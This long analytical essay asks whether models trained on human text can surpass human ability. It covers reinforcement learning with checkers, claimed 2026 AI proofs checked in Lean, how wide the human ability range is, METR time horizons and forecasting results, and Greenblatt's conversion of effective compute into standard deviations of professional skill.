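Models can fail to make even simple connections. Abreu and colleagues asked a model with a billion parameters questions that joined two facts known to different writers. It recalled almost all of the single facts but answered only 34 per cent of the joined questions correctly, while simple guessing strategies got 20 per cent. Training it on more varied wording raised this to 37 per cent. When it wrote down the linking fact before answering, it got over 60 per cent, because this turned one hard question into two easy ones. So a model may have learned both halves of a discovery but not connect them unless something prompts it to work through them.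 Most of the 12.5 million pairs are also useless, and someone has to find the useful ones.

Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover skill discovery, in which a model learns to do something that none of the people who wrote its training text could do. For that, the model needs information from somewhere other than those writers.

### Learning from a checker

Reinforcement learning can provide that information. A computer can check that a program passes its tests, or that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, even if no person could have written the program or the proof.

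Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. Software can run 10,000 attempts, keep the ten or so that a checker accepts, and train the model to produce more like them. The model might then succeed once in ten attempts and start to solve some harder problems that it previously had practically no chance of solving. After many rounds, it may be able to do things that appear nowhere in its original training text.

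DeepMind's AlphaZero worked in a similar way. As Genewein and colleagues describe it, a network suggests promising moves, a search program uses extra computation to improve the choice, and the network then learns from the improved choices, which makes the next search more efficient. They expect that developers could use the same cycle to produce text just beyond a language model's current ability. They also cite evidence that a model trained repeatedly on its own unimproved output stops improving and can get worse. Search and checking help because they add something that the model's first guess didn't contain.

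This partly answers the demand for a new internet. Developers still have to pay for the extra computation, as Dearnaley says, but they don't need smarter writers to begin with. His postscript exempts mathematics, and perhaps programming, for this reason. He thought AI mathematicians might become extraordinary long before AI scientists did, because it takes much longer to find out whether a piece of science is correct and valuable.

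Some researchers doubted that reinforcement learning adds new abilities. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared pretrained models with the same models after reinforcement learning. With hundreds of attempts at each problem, the pretrained versions solved at least as many problems. This suggested that the training had only made the models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally. Reinforcement learning does have such a limit, since a checker has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds. But the models in that study were much weaker than the ones that worked on open problems a year later.

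### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems are a good test of whether training on human text keeps a model near human level, because there is no human solution to imitate. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten problems in fields from group theory to lattice cryptography. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's prices. People then wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model translated each one into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

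On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on more than 370 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

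Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus and had been open since 1991. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the proof to 18 October, and the Lean version followed a day later. The result implies two other famous conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle around. People had proved the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025.

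On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Riemann proposed in 1859 that the number of primes below a given number stays very close to a certain estimate, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it ever since. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the proof in about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Experts had already examined that statement. Several independent proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

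Alpöge gave Claude months of expert guidance on the Riemann proof, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from single prompts, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) relates Alpöge's account that he began the search in an easier setting, then moved it to another in which he thought two ideas could be combined. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do with little help.

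Together, these results show that a system that began by predicting human text can go beyond everyone who wrote that text. Specialists had worked on local smoothing for 35 years without proving it, so there was no proof to copy. These models were also trained with reinforcement learning and given a lot of time to think, so the results don't show that prediction alone would have been enough.

They also come from the field that Dearnaley had exempted. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reaction, which was that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He included making better AI, and many parts of engineering qualify too. A choice between research proposals can't be definitely tested, at least until someone carries them out, and models were still worse than experts at making such choices in the same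 month.

### Whether a model can form new concepts

It is still unclear what kind of thinking went into the Riemann proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that the proof is longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. Alpöge has said that versions in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. All of this would fit a proof made by combining known ideas on an enormous scale. The code might also contain entirely new ideas, but mathematicians will need a long time to find out.

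Genewein and colleagues use the term "abstraction barrier" for the possibility that models can only combine existing concepts, a hypothesis that comes from one of them, Alexander Lerchner. People worked out concepts such as force by watching the world and testing their ideas against it, while a model finds the finished concept in its training text. Lerchner suspects that a model can therefore rearrange human concepts very well but can't form new basic ones, because it has no experience of the world to form them from. If so, its superhuman results would come only from speed and memory.

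Genewein and colleagues imagine a model that trains on as many tokens as a modern one, but only on scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

A model trained only on text available in 1650 probably couldn't have come up with general relativity, but no person of 1650 could have either. The theory came more than two centuries after Newton's laws, and physicists needed new instruments and experiments to get there. The model might fail only because its training text didn't contain the observations. To show that models lack an ability that people have, one would need to give both the same observations and the same chance to make more.

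AlphaZero is a small-scale counterexample. It taught itself chess without any human games. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted some of its strategic ideas and showed examples to four leading grandmasters, who then became better at finding the program's moves. AlphaZero had formed chess concepts that were new to them. But chess has exact rules, and the program could test an idea in a fraction of a second.

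Physical science is slower because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, a machine that has to form its concepts from raw measurements and test them against nature must wait for chemical reactions and living things, however fast it thinks. They don't think this barrier rules out superintelligence, because millions of fast copies working together might outperform any human organisation even if no copy had a new basic idea.

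Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a fairer version of the thought experiment. He would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein finished in 1915 (*'It's Soon'*, Free Press Journal, 2026).

By 1911 most of the ideas behind general relativity were in print. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Mathematicians had already developed the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The system could check its candidate theories against this excess, which is about 43 seconds of arc per century.

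If a machine passed the test, Lerchner could say that it had only combined existing ideas. But by that standard Einstein also only combined existing ideas, and a limit that Einstein never exceeded would hardly keep machines near the human level.

Researchers have already trained small models on old texts, for other purposes. In late 2025 Daniel Göttlich, Hans-Joachim Voth and colleagues described Ranke-4B, a family of models with four billion parameters each. One of them trained only on text written up to 1913, so that scholars could question a model with no knowledge of the First World War. It trained on 80 billion tokens, while Qwen3 trained on 450 times as many. If a model like this failed to discover general relativity, the shortage of text would explain the failure just as well as the abstraction barrier.

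A proper test would also need a strong reasoner that had never seen modern physics. Developers would have to write reinforcement learning problems that revealed none of it, and a single footnote by a later editor in a digitised book could spoil the experiment.

### Where a discovery came from

Without a cut-off date, it can be very hard to tell whether a model found something or picked it up from people. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train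 Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team can't access them, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

The agents may have found the system by themselves, since two groups that search similar databases for similar patterns can easily find the same thing. Information from the Copenhagen conversations could also have reached the model by a route unknown to Anthropic. Or people at Anthropic may have guided the search more than the announcement suggested, which Mestre thought more likely, though he didn't allege deliberate copying. The enzymes would look the same in each case, so we can't tell from the discovery which account is true.

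Complete records of what people told the agents and what the agents tried would help, as would repeating the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team first used Claude. Even a clear answer would be little evidence about the abstraction barrier, because in early October nobody knew what the enzymes do. Noticing an overlooked pattern in a huge database takes scale and patience, but explaining its function might take a new idea.

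First Proof, held in early 2026, was a cleaner test of whether a model's solutions come from its training text. Eleven mathematicians set ten research problems that came from their own unpublished work and had never appeared on the internet, and gave AI developers a week to solve them. An unreleased OpenAI model probably solved at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*, after the company had first claimed six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the mathematicians who set them solved them.

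This design makes it very unlikely that a model copied the answer. But people had already solved all ten problems, so the test can show only that a model matches specialists. Biologists could go further by asking a model what an unstudied enzyme does and publishing its prediction before anyone runs the experiment.

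## How wide the human range is and how quickly machines cross it

A model that can solve specialists' unpublished problems is near the top of the human range in one field. How much we can infer from this about what comes next depends on how wide that range is and how long machines take to cross it.

In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed the intelligence tests that carry his name, collected measurements of human abilities, from running speed to memory span. In groups of about a thousand, people near the top usually performed only two or three times as well as people near the bottom. Nobody can calculate such ratios for IQ, because its scale has no true zero.

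The range is much wider for difficult work. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes that the fastest runners are only two to four times as fast as mediocre ones, depending on the distance. But William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

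Shockley, who as a boy had missed the cut-off for Terman's study, had an explanation that fits both sets of figures. Small differences in simple abilities can produce very large differences in complicated work. To publish a paper, for example, a scientist has to choose a good problem, make progress on it, know when to stop, write up the results and so on. If there are eight such factors and they multiply, someone who is 50 per cent better at each will publish about 26 times as many papers (1.5⁸).

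The choice of task also affects how wide the human range looks. The average person can't prove a famous conjecture, but this is weak evidence of a wide range, because a problem that most people could solve would never have become famous. Training also accounts for some of the width. Most adults couldn't read a thousand years ago, and most can now because of schools rather than better brains.

How wide the human range looks can depend on whether scores are compared by subtraction or by division. In an experiment from the 1960s, monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn to pick the odd object out of a set, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human learners 138. The children were slightly closer to the best humans than to the monkeys by subtraction (622 trials apart versus 710), but much closer to the monkeys by division, because the monkeys needed about twice as many trials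 as the children, who needed more than five times as many as the best humans.

### The chess example

Chess has a standard measure of skill, the Elo rating. It predicts a player's average score against an opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)),

where *A* is the player's own rating and *B* is the opponent's. Equal ratings give ½, and each 400 points of advantage multiply the ratio of the two players' scores by ten.

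A typical casual chess player has a rating of very roughly 1000. Magnus Carlsen is rated about 2850, and Stockfish 15, a 2022 version of the leading chess engine, is rated about 3620. The engine's rating comes from games against other engines, so it is only loosely comparable to human ratings.

On these figures, Carlsen is much nearer to the engine (770 points) than to the typical player (1,850 points). An average club player, at perhaps 1600, would still be 1,250 points below him. According to the formula, the typical player would score about one point in 42,000 games against Carlsen. Carlsen would score about one point in 85 games against Stockfish, so even the best human would lose to the engine almost every time.

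It is harder to decide how many times larger one gap is than another. Suppose a very weak player has a rating of zero. The typical player outscores this person by 316 to 1, and Carlsen outscores the typical player by 42,000 to 1, so one could call Carlsen's lead 133 times as large as the typical player's. In rating points it is only 1.85 times as large. Points are the better choice because gaps in points can be added together, while these ratios have to be multiplied. Two gaps the size of the smaller one would add up to more than Carlsen's lead over the typical player.

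But a rating gap isn't a quantity of intelligence either. Adding 1,000 to everybody's rating wouldn't change any prediction, so the scale has no true zero. The gaps also depend on the rules. If officials decided half of all chess games by tossing a coin, a perfect player would score only 75 per cent against a hopeless one. The formula would then put them about 190 points apart, although neither had become better or worse at chess.

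Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement. Scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

### How long machines took in the past

AI Impacts also looked at how long machines had taken to cross the human range at particular tasks.

| Task | Lower point | Upper point | Time taken |
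|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rating of 1300 | Rating of 2800, about world champion | About 40 years |
| Checkers (draughts) | Respectable amateur, 1952 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner | Most of the way to the top professionals | About 25 years |
| *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz | Weaker champions | Best champion, 2011 | Two or three years |

The quiz figure covers only the top of the range, and AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole range took at least a decade. These times are far longer than the month Yudkowsky suggested in 2008. But most of the examples are board games, and nearly all the progress came from methods very different from those behind language models.

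The speed of progress depends heavily on the method. A reader of Slate Star Codex pointed out that old chess programs examined every possible sequence of moves to a certain depth. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking one move further takes about 30 times as much computation. If computing power doubles every two years, a 30-fold increase takes almost ten years. Real programs did better by skipping many bad lines, but they still needed exponential growth in computing power to improve steadily. The 40 years may therefore reflect an inefficient method more than the range of human skill.

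In Go, the time machines took to cross the human range depends heavily on where we start counting. In 1997 the best program needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old. In September 2015, still no program had beaten a professional in an even game. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned to judge positions, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. That was almost 20 years after the game against the child, but only six months after September 2015.

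AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to playing better than the best human in three days of training, but engineers had spent decades learning how to build a program that could do this. The three days are the length of one training run, which can cross the human range much faster than the field as a whole does.

Chess engines kept improving almost as fast after they passed the best human players. They took 40 years to climb from a rating of 1300 to 2800, about 38 points a year. In the 25 years between Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov in 1997 and Stockfish 15, they gained roughly 800 more, about 33 a year.

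### The record for language models

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020, wrote fluent paragraphs but often failed at simple sums. A little under six and a half years later, Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Several series of test results cover the last part of this period in more detail.

The steepest rise in scores was on Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath. The best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent.

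Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that the organisation corrected 12 of the problems and removed seven in June 2026, between the earlier and later results, so errors in the test may have caused some of the earlier failures. These errors can't explain much of the rise. Even if all 19 problems had been impossible to get right, GPT-5 Pro's score would have been 6 out of the other 29, or 21 per cent.

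However, Tier 4 covers only the very top of the human range. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, so nearly everyone alive would score zero on the hardest tier. The 14 months machines took to go from 5 to 97.6 per cent are therefore not the time they took to cross the whole human range.

Harder problems can remain even after a machine gets a nearly perfect score on a test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3 per cent), and the other systems solved none.

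METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, uses a measure based on how long tasks take people. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it as the 50 per cent time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

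chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. The curve has the same form as Elo's, with the task as the opponent. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

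The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it had reached 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months. They also find that on coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people tested.

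We can roughly convert this rate into human differences. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that an error in the human times as large as the typical spread between one professional and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Models cover a factor of 2.3 in

3.6 × log₂ 2.3 ≈ 4.3 months.

So about four months of machine progress equals an ordinary difference in speed between two professionals. Speed would vary far more across the whole population, because METR hires only people who are good at this work.

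Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. As a result, moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons, since it changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis.

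Outside mathematics and software, forecasting is the closest thing to a recorded case of machines crossing the human range. The website Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on questions about future events. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots lost. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the whole series of scores.

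| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. However, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot.

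ForecastBench, a separate test, also includes ordinary people. By October 2025 models had overtaken the median member of the public but not superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events (*AI forecasting in 2026*). By the summer of 2026 they had probably caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. This suggests models took about nine months to go from the middle of the human range to the top, or longer if they passed the public well before October.

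This parity may not reflect similar ability. Some questions come with the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The copier line* reports that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the price they were shown. If people and models both stay close to that price, they will get similar scores whatever their own ability.

Two seasons of near-equality fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained forecasters. They also fit the possibility that AI is overtaking the best human forecasters, as chess engines overtook the best players in the 1990s. Only results from later seasons can distinguish between these two explanations.

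### Whether the record refutes a fast crossing

Scott Alexander once illustrated a sudden leap with an AI that was as smart as a cow on 1 January and had proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. Critics of Yudkowsky's chart say that its defenders used to expect AI to cross the human range about that quickly, in days, weeks or months, but that language models have spent years inside it. Some add that counting years understates how much growth in effective compute the crossing has taken. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it has increased two or three million times since GPT-3.

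One reply is that the crossing began much later than GPT-3, because language models hardly reasoned at all until late 2024. About eight months later, two AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Research-level results followed within another year or so, which would mean the crossing in mathematics took about two years. But earlier models could already write essays and pass professional exams that most adults would fail, so anyone who dates the start to late 2024 has to explain why those abilities didn't count.

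Other defenders think language models are the wrong kind of machine for the test. They argue, much as Dearnaley does, that pretraining quickly brings a model to roughly human level, but developers then run out of better text and have to invent new methods one at a time. If so, progress slows because of a shortage of data, and a machine that learned as people do might still cross the human range quickly.

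If that were the full explanation, progress should have slowed once developers could no longer rely on pretraining. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows no such slowdown. The time horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but about every 131 days for models released from 2023 onwards. A defender can answer that new methods work best on software tasks, which a computer can check. But this argument also means that no evidence about language models can count against the prediction, so none can count in its favour either.

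A related suggestion is that models make up for modest intelligence with enormous knowledge. If a large increase in knowledge produces only a small increase in performance, a machine that advances mainly by learning more facts and techniques will improve slowly, even if a small change in brain design separates an ordinary person from a genius. The suggestion fits the evidence that models need far more data than people do, but it is hard to test because nobody can measure a model's intelligence separately from its knowledge.

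The 2008 prediction that machines would cross the human range in a month was too short, and the decades that earlier programs needed were also a poor guide. In mathematics, language models have crossed large parts of the range in a few years. In forecasting, they went from the level of the public to that of experts in about a year. That is fast enough to matter to anyone making plans, but it gave people time to notice, which a month would not have done.

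### Why there is no single crossing date

All of these dates are for particular tasks, and models' abilities are uneven, so progress on one task doesn't always match progress on another. In October 2026 First Proof (2026) gave AI systems ten more research problems. ProofCouncil, a system built around GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of them. Supervisors expect graduate students to find and credit the right papers, but reviewers thought that only seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, and that only four of Astra's did when it worked without that system.

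The contrast is sharper on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So models had passed skilled professionals at one part of AI research but remained well below them at another.

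Even among fields where developers can check answers, the leading model varies. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra ranked first in mathematics on Epoch AI's index, with a score of 170, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, with 164 to Claude's 167. The question of when "AI" passed people can therefore refer to different models for different tasks.

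Suppose there are 20 kinds of task, and on each one a machine takes two years to get from the level of the weakest person to that of the best. If it enters the human range on one new task each year, it leaves the range on the last task 21 years after entering it on the first. The machine's average percentile therefore takes two decades to get from the bottom to the top, even though each crossing takes only two years. For most of that period, the machine is inside the human range on only two tasks and far above or below it on the rest.

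Alexander considered this kind of explanation in 2017. He thought self-driving cars were already better than people at reacting quickly and not getting lost, but worse at coping with ice or an animal in the road. He was surprised that the average of such extremes fell inside the human range so often. But if machines cross the human range at different times for different abilities, their average percentile will stay within that range for most of the transition.

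The time between crossings in different fields depends partly on how much the fields' time horizons differ and how fast they grow. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, but they have grown at similar exponential rates in the fields it has studied. If one field's horizon is a thousand times shorter than another's and both double every 3.6 months, the first is ten doublings, or three years, behind. Some people who accept that models are uneven therefore still expect them to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. If they are right, a single line for intelligence would be accurate enough for a rough forecast. It would be misleading if judgment improved much more slowly than programming, and there are too few results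 on judgment to know whether it does.

Whole jobs complicate the comparison further because they require many abilities at once. A model could do most accounting tasks better than the weakest accountant and still be unable to replace one if it regularly forgot what clients had told it. A model may therefore surpass the average professional at most of a job's separate tasks before it surpasses the worst professional at the whole job.

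### What a fair test would record

A fair test of the claim that machines cross the human range quickly would record when a machine overtook the median person and when it overtook the best person. Finding those dates only requires knowing who did better, so researchers don't need a unit of intelligence to measure the distance between the two people.

Researchers measuring how quickly machines cross the human range would need to choose the tasks in advance, include some that depend on judgment, and report every failure. They would also need to keep the same rules every year and use fresh questions of the same difficulty, so that newer models couldn't have seen the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom designed their test partly to address the mathematician Terence Tao's complaints that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. Each system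 in their study worked alone, on the same problems, with the same budget.

Measuring how quickly machines cross the human range would also require testing many more people. FrontierMath has no useful scores for ordinary adults, and METR's professionals have about five years' experience on average. Researchers would have to test people from the weakest to the best on each task and record how much each had practised, since otherwise the bottom of the range might consist of people who had never tried the task. They would then record when a machine first passed the 5th percentile, the median and the best person on each task, and how much computation had gone into training and running it. The computation matters because crossing the range in two years while developers increase effective compute 100-fold means something different from crossing it in two years with unchanged resources.

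Finally, the researchers would have to record how long machines took to reach the level of the weakest human, and agree beforehand on what to compare the time spent crossing the human range with. The choice matters because the five years Yudkowsky counts are a small part of AI's history but more than three quarters of the time since GPT-3.

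## Forecasts that measure superintelligence in units of human difference

How long machines take to cross the range of human intelligence doesn't show how far beyond it they will go. Forecasters can extrapolate effective compute, but few readers know what a system with a million times as much effective compute could do. Some forecasters therefore convert effective compute into differences between people, which requires estimating how much of it corresponds to a given difference.

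### Greenblatt's exchange rate

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made such a forecast in June 2025, in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* His median guess is that better algorithms would raise effective compute by six orders of magnitude in the year after AI systems took over all the research at an AI company. He supposes developers would split each tenfold increase among running three times as many copies of a model, running each copy 1.25 times as fast, and making the model 1.2 SDs more capable. These SDs measure the spread of ability within a profession, such as software engineering, not in the whole population.

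Six orders of magnitude then give

- copies: 3⁶ = 729, which he rounds up to 1,000 times as many
- speed: 1.25⁶ ≈ 3.8, or about four times as fast
- ability: 6 × 1.2 = 7.2 SDs.

He guesses that the company would start the year with 20,000 copies, each working 50 times as fast as a person and about as well as the tenth-best AI researcher in the world. Together they would do the work of a million such researchers. By the end of the year there would be 20 million copies working 200 times as fast as a person, equal to four billion researchers. Each copy would start between half and one standard deviation below the best human, depending on the field, and finish about six standard deviations above.

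To illustrate this, Greenblatt imagines a profession with two million members. For ability above that of its top-ranked member, he imagines picking the best person from many copies of the Earth.

| SDs above the median | Position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000th |
| 1 | About 300,000th |
| 2 | About 50,000th |
| 3 | About 2,700th |
| 4 | 63rd |
| 5 | Just above the best person |
| 6 | Best on 500 Earths |
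| 7 | Best on 400,000 Earths |
| 11 | Best on about 2.6 × 10²¹ Earths |

Greenblatt doesn't give the number of Earths for 11 SDs, but it can be calculated from the same normal curve. He thinks human variation probably ends somewhere between 7 and 9 SDs above the median, so he doesn't mean that a person at 11 SDs could exist.

Much of his forecast doesn't depend on the SDs. Even if the copies gained no ability during the year, the company would still have the equivalent of four billion of the world's best researchers, which would be enough to transform any field where thinking is the main limit.

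### Where the 1.2 comes from

Greenblatt's first source is exams that both people and models have taken. He converted the percentiles of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into SDs and took the difference. GPT-4 was ahead by 1.2 SDs on the American law school entrance test, 0.5 on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on the quantitative and verbal parts of a graduate entrance test, and 1.9 on a calculus exam. The average lead is 1.2 SDs. He estimates that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3.5, so the gain is about one SD per order of magnitude.

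Greenblatt found a similar rate in contests. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about one standard deviation better than the previous model, both on the programming site Codeforces and on a mathematics contest for strong American school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much computation as o1, and he thinks the increase in computation from o1-preview to o1 was probably about as large.

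A reader objected that these tenfold steps cover only reinforcement learning. If pretraining used one unit of computation, and reinforcement learning used 0.1 units for o1 and one unit for o3, the total rose from 1.1 to 2 units. That is only about a quarter of an order of magnitude, so the rate would be almost four SDs per order of magnitude. Greenblatt replied that most of the gain on contest problems comes from reinforcement learning, so he expected the error to be small.

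Brains give a higher figure. Greenblatt takes one SD of brain size to be about 12 per cent of volume, and to go with about 0.3 SDs of IQ. A brain ten times as large would be

ln 10 / ln 1.12 ≈ 20 SDs

above average in size, and 20 × 0.3 is six SDs of IQ. But developers who increase a model's computation tenfold usually spend only half of the increase, in orders of magnitude, on a larger model and the other half on more data. On that basis the figure is three SDs. His full range is two to six.

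This is the weakest of his sources, and he gives it little weight. Nobody has a brain ten times the normal size, and the correlation between brain size and intelligence may not be entirely causal. A commenter on *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, Beren Millidge's essay on why people differ so much, points out that the insulation of nerve fibres, the energy supply of cells and general bodily health also affect intelligence. Someone with few harmful mutations may have a brain that is both larger and better, and enlarging the brain would copy only the first of those advantages.

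The last source is AlphaGo Zero. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human player to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt counts that as a gain of 1.9 SDs from a little under three times the computation, or about four SDs per tenfold increase. He warns that a single run can make progress look too fast, and he thinks the rate might be closer to one SD if the program couldn't search ahead during play.

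He reached 1.2 by judgment rather than by averaging. He gave the most weight to the language models and raised the estimate a little because of the higher figures. He describes it as "a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars". He later added that developers who put everything into ability, rather than into more copies or greater speed, might get 1.3 or 1.4.

### The rank-order model

Greenblatt also considers a simpler rule, in which each order of magnitude improves a model's rank among professionals by a factor of 20. A model that was the 2,000th-best engineer would become the 100th-best. Six orders of magnitude would improve its rank by a factor of 20⁶, or 64 million, so a model that began as tenth-best would end as the best across 6.4 million Earths.

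On a normal curve for a profession of two million, that is only about 7.4 SDs above the median, or 2.4 SDs above the best person. The SD model puts the same system more than six SDs above the best person. The two estimates differ because each further SD is a bigger jump in rank than the last. Going from the median to one SD above it improves a person's rank about threefold, while going from three SDs to four improves it 43-fold.

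Greenblatt thinks the rank-order model is more accurate around the level of the best humans, where the SD model predicts faster progress than history shows, but that the rank-order model predicts progress that is too slow beyond that level. His example is Go. He estimates that the best program developers could now build would be three to eight orders of magnitude of effective compute past the point where machines overtook people, and he expects it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Under the rank-order rule, a program three orders of magnitude past that point would only match the best player from 8,000 Earths, but one eight orders past it would match the best from 26 billion. So the example counts against the rule only if the lead is less than about seven orders of magnitude, or if no human on any number of Earths could play that well.

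### Fifty IQ points for every tenfold increase

An essay posted on an online forum in 2026 reaches a much higher rate by comparing two sets of curves. Many modern IQ tests assume that a person's chance of answering a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*x* − *d*)/*w*)),

where *x* is the person's ability, *d* is the question's difficulty and *w* is how gradually the chance rises. This is the form of the Elo formula again. Going from a 10 per cent chance to a 90 per cent chance takes about 4.4*w*. For a typical question, the essay puts that at 50 IQ points, with most questions between 25 and 70.

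AI models' scores on a benchmark follow a similar curve when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute. Scores on a typical benchmark rise from 10 to 90 per cent over about one order of magnitude of effective compute, which takes about a year at recent rates. If both curves cover the same amount of ability, 50 IQ points correspond to one order of magnitude. The essay gives this figure as a guess, with a range of 25 to 100 points.

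A reader objected that the width of the benchmark curves comes from how benchmarks are designed. Nobody releases a test that models already pass, and designers make tests hard enough that models won't pass them too soon. The curves might therefore look much the same however fast AI was improving.

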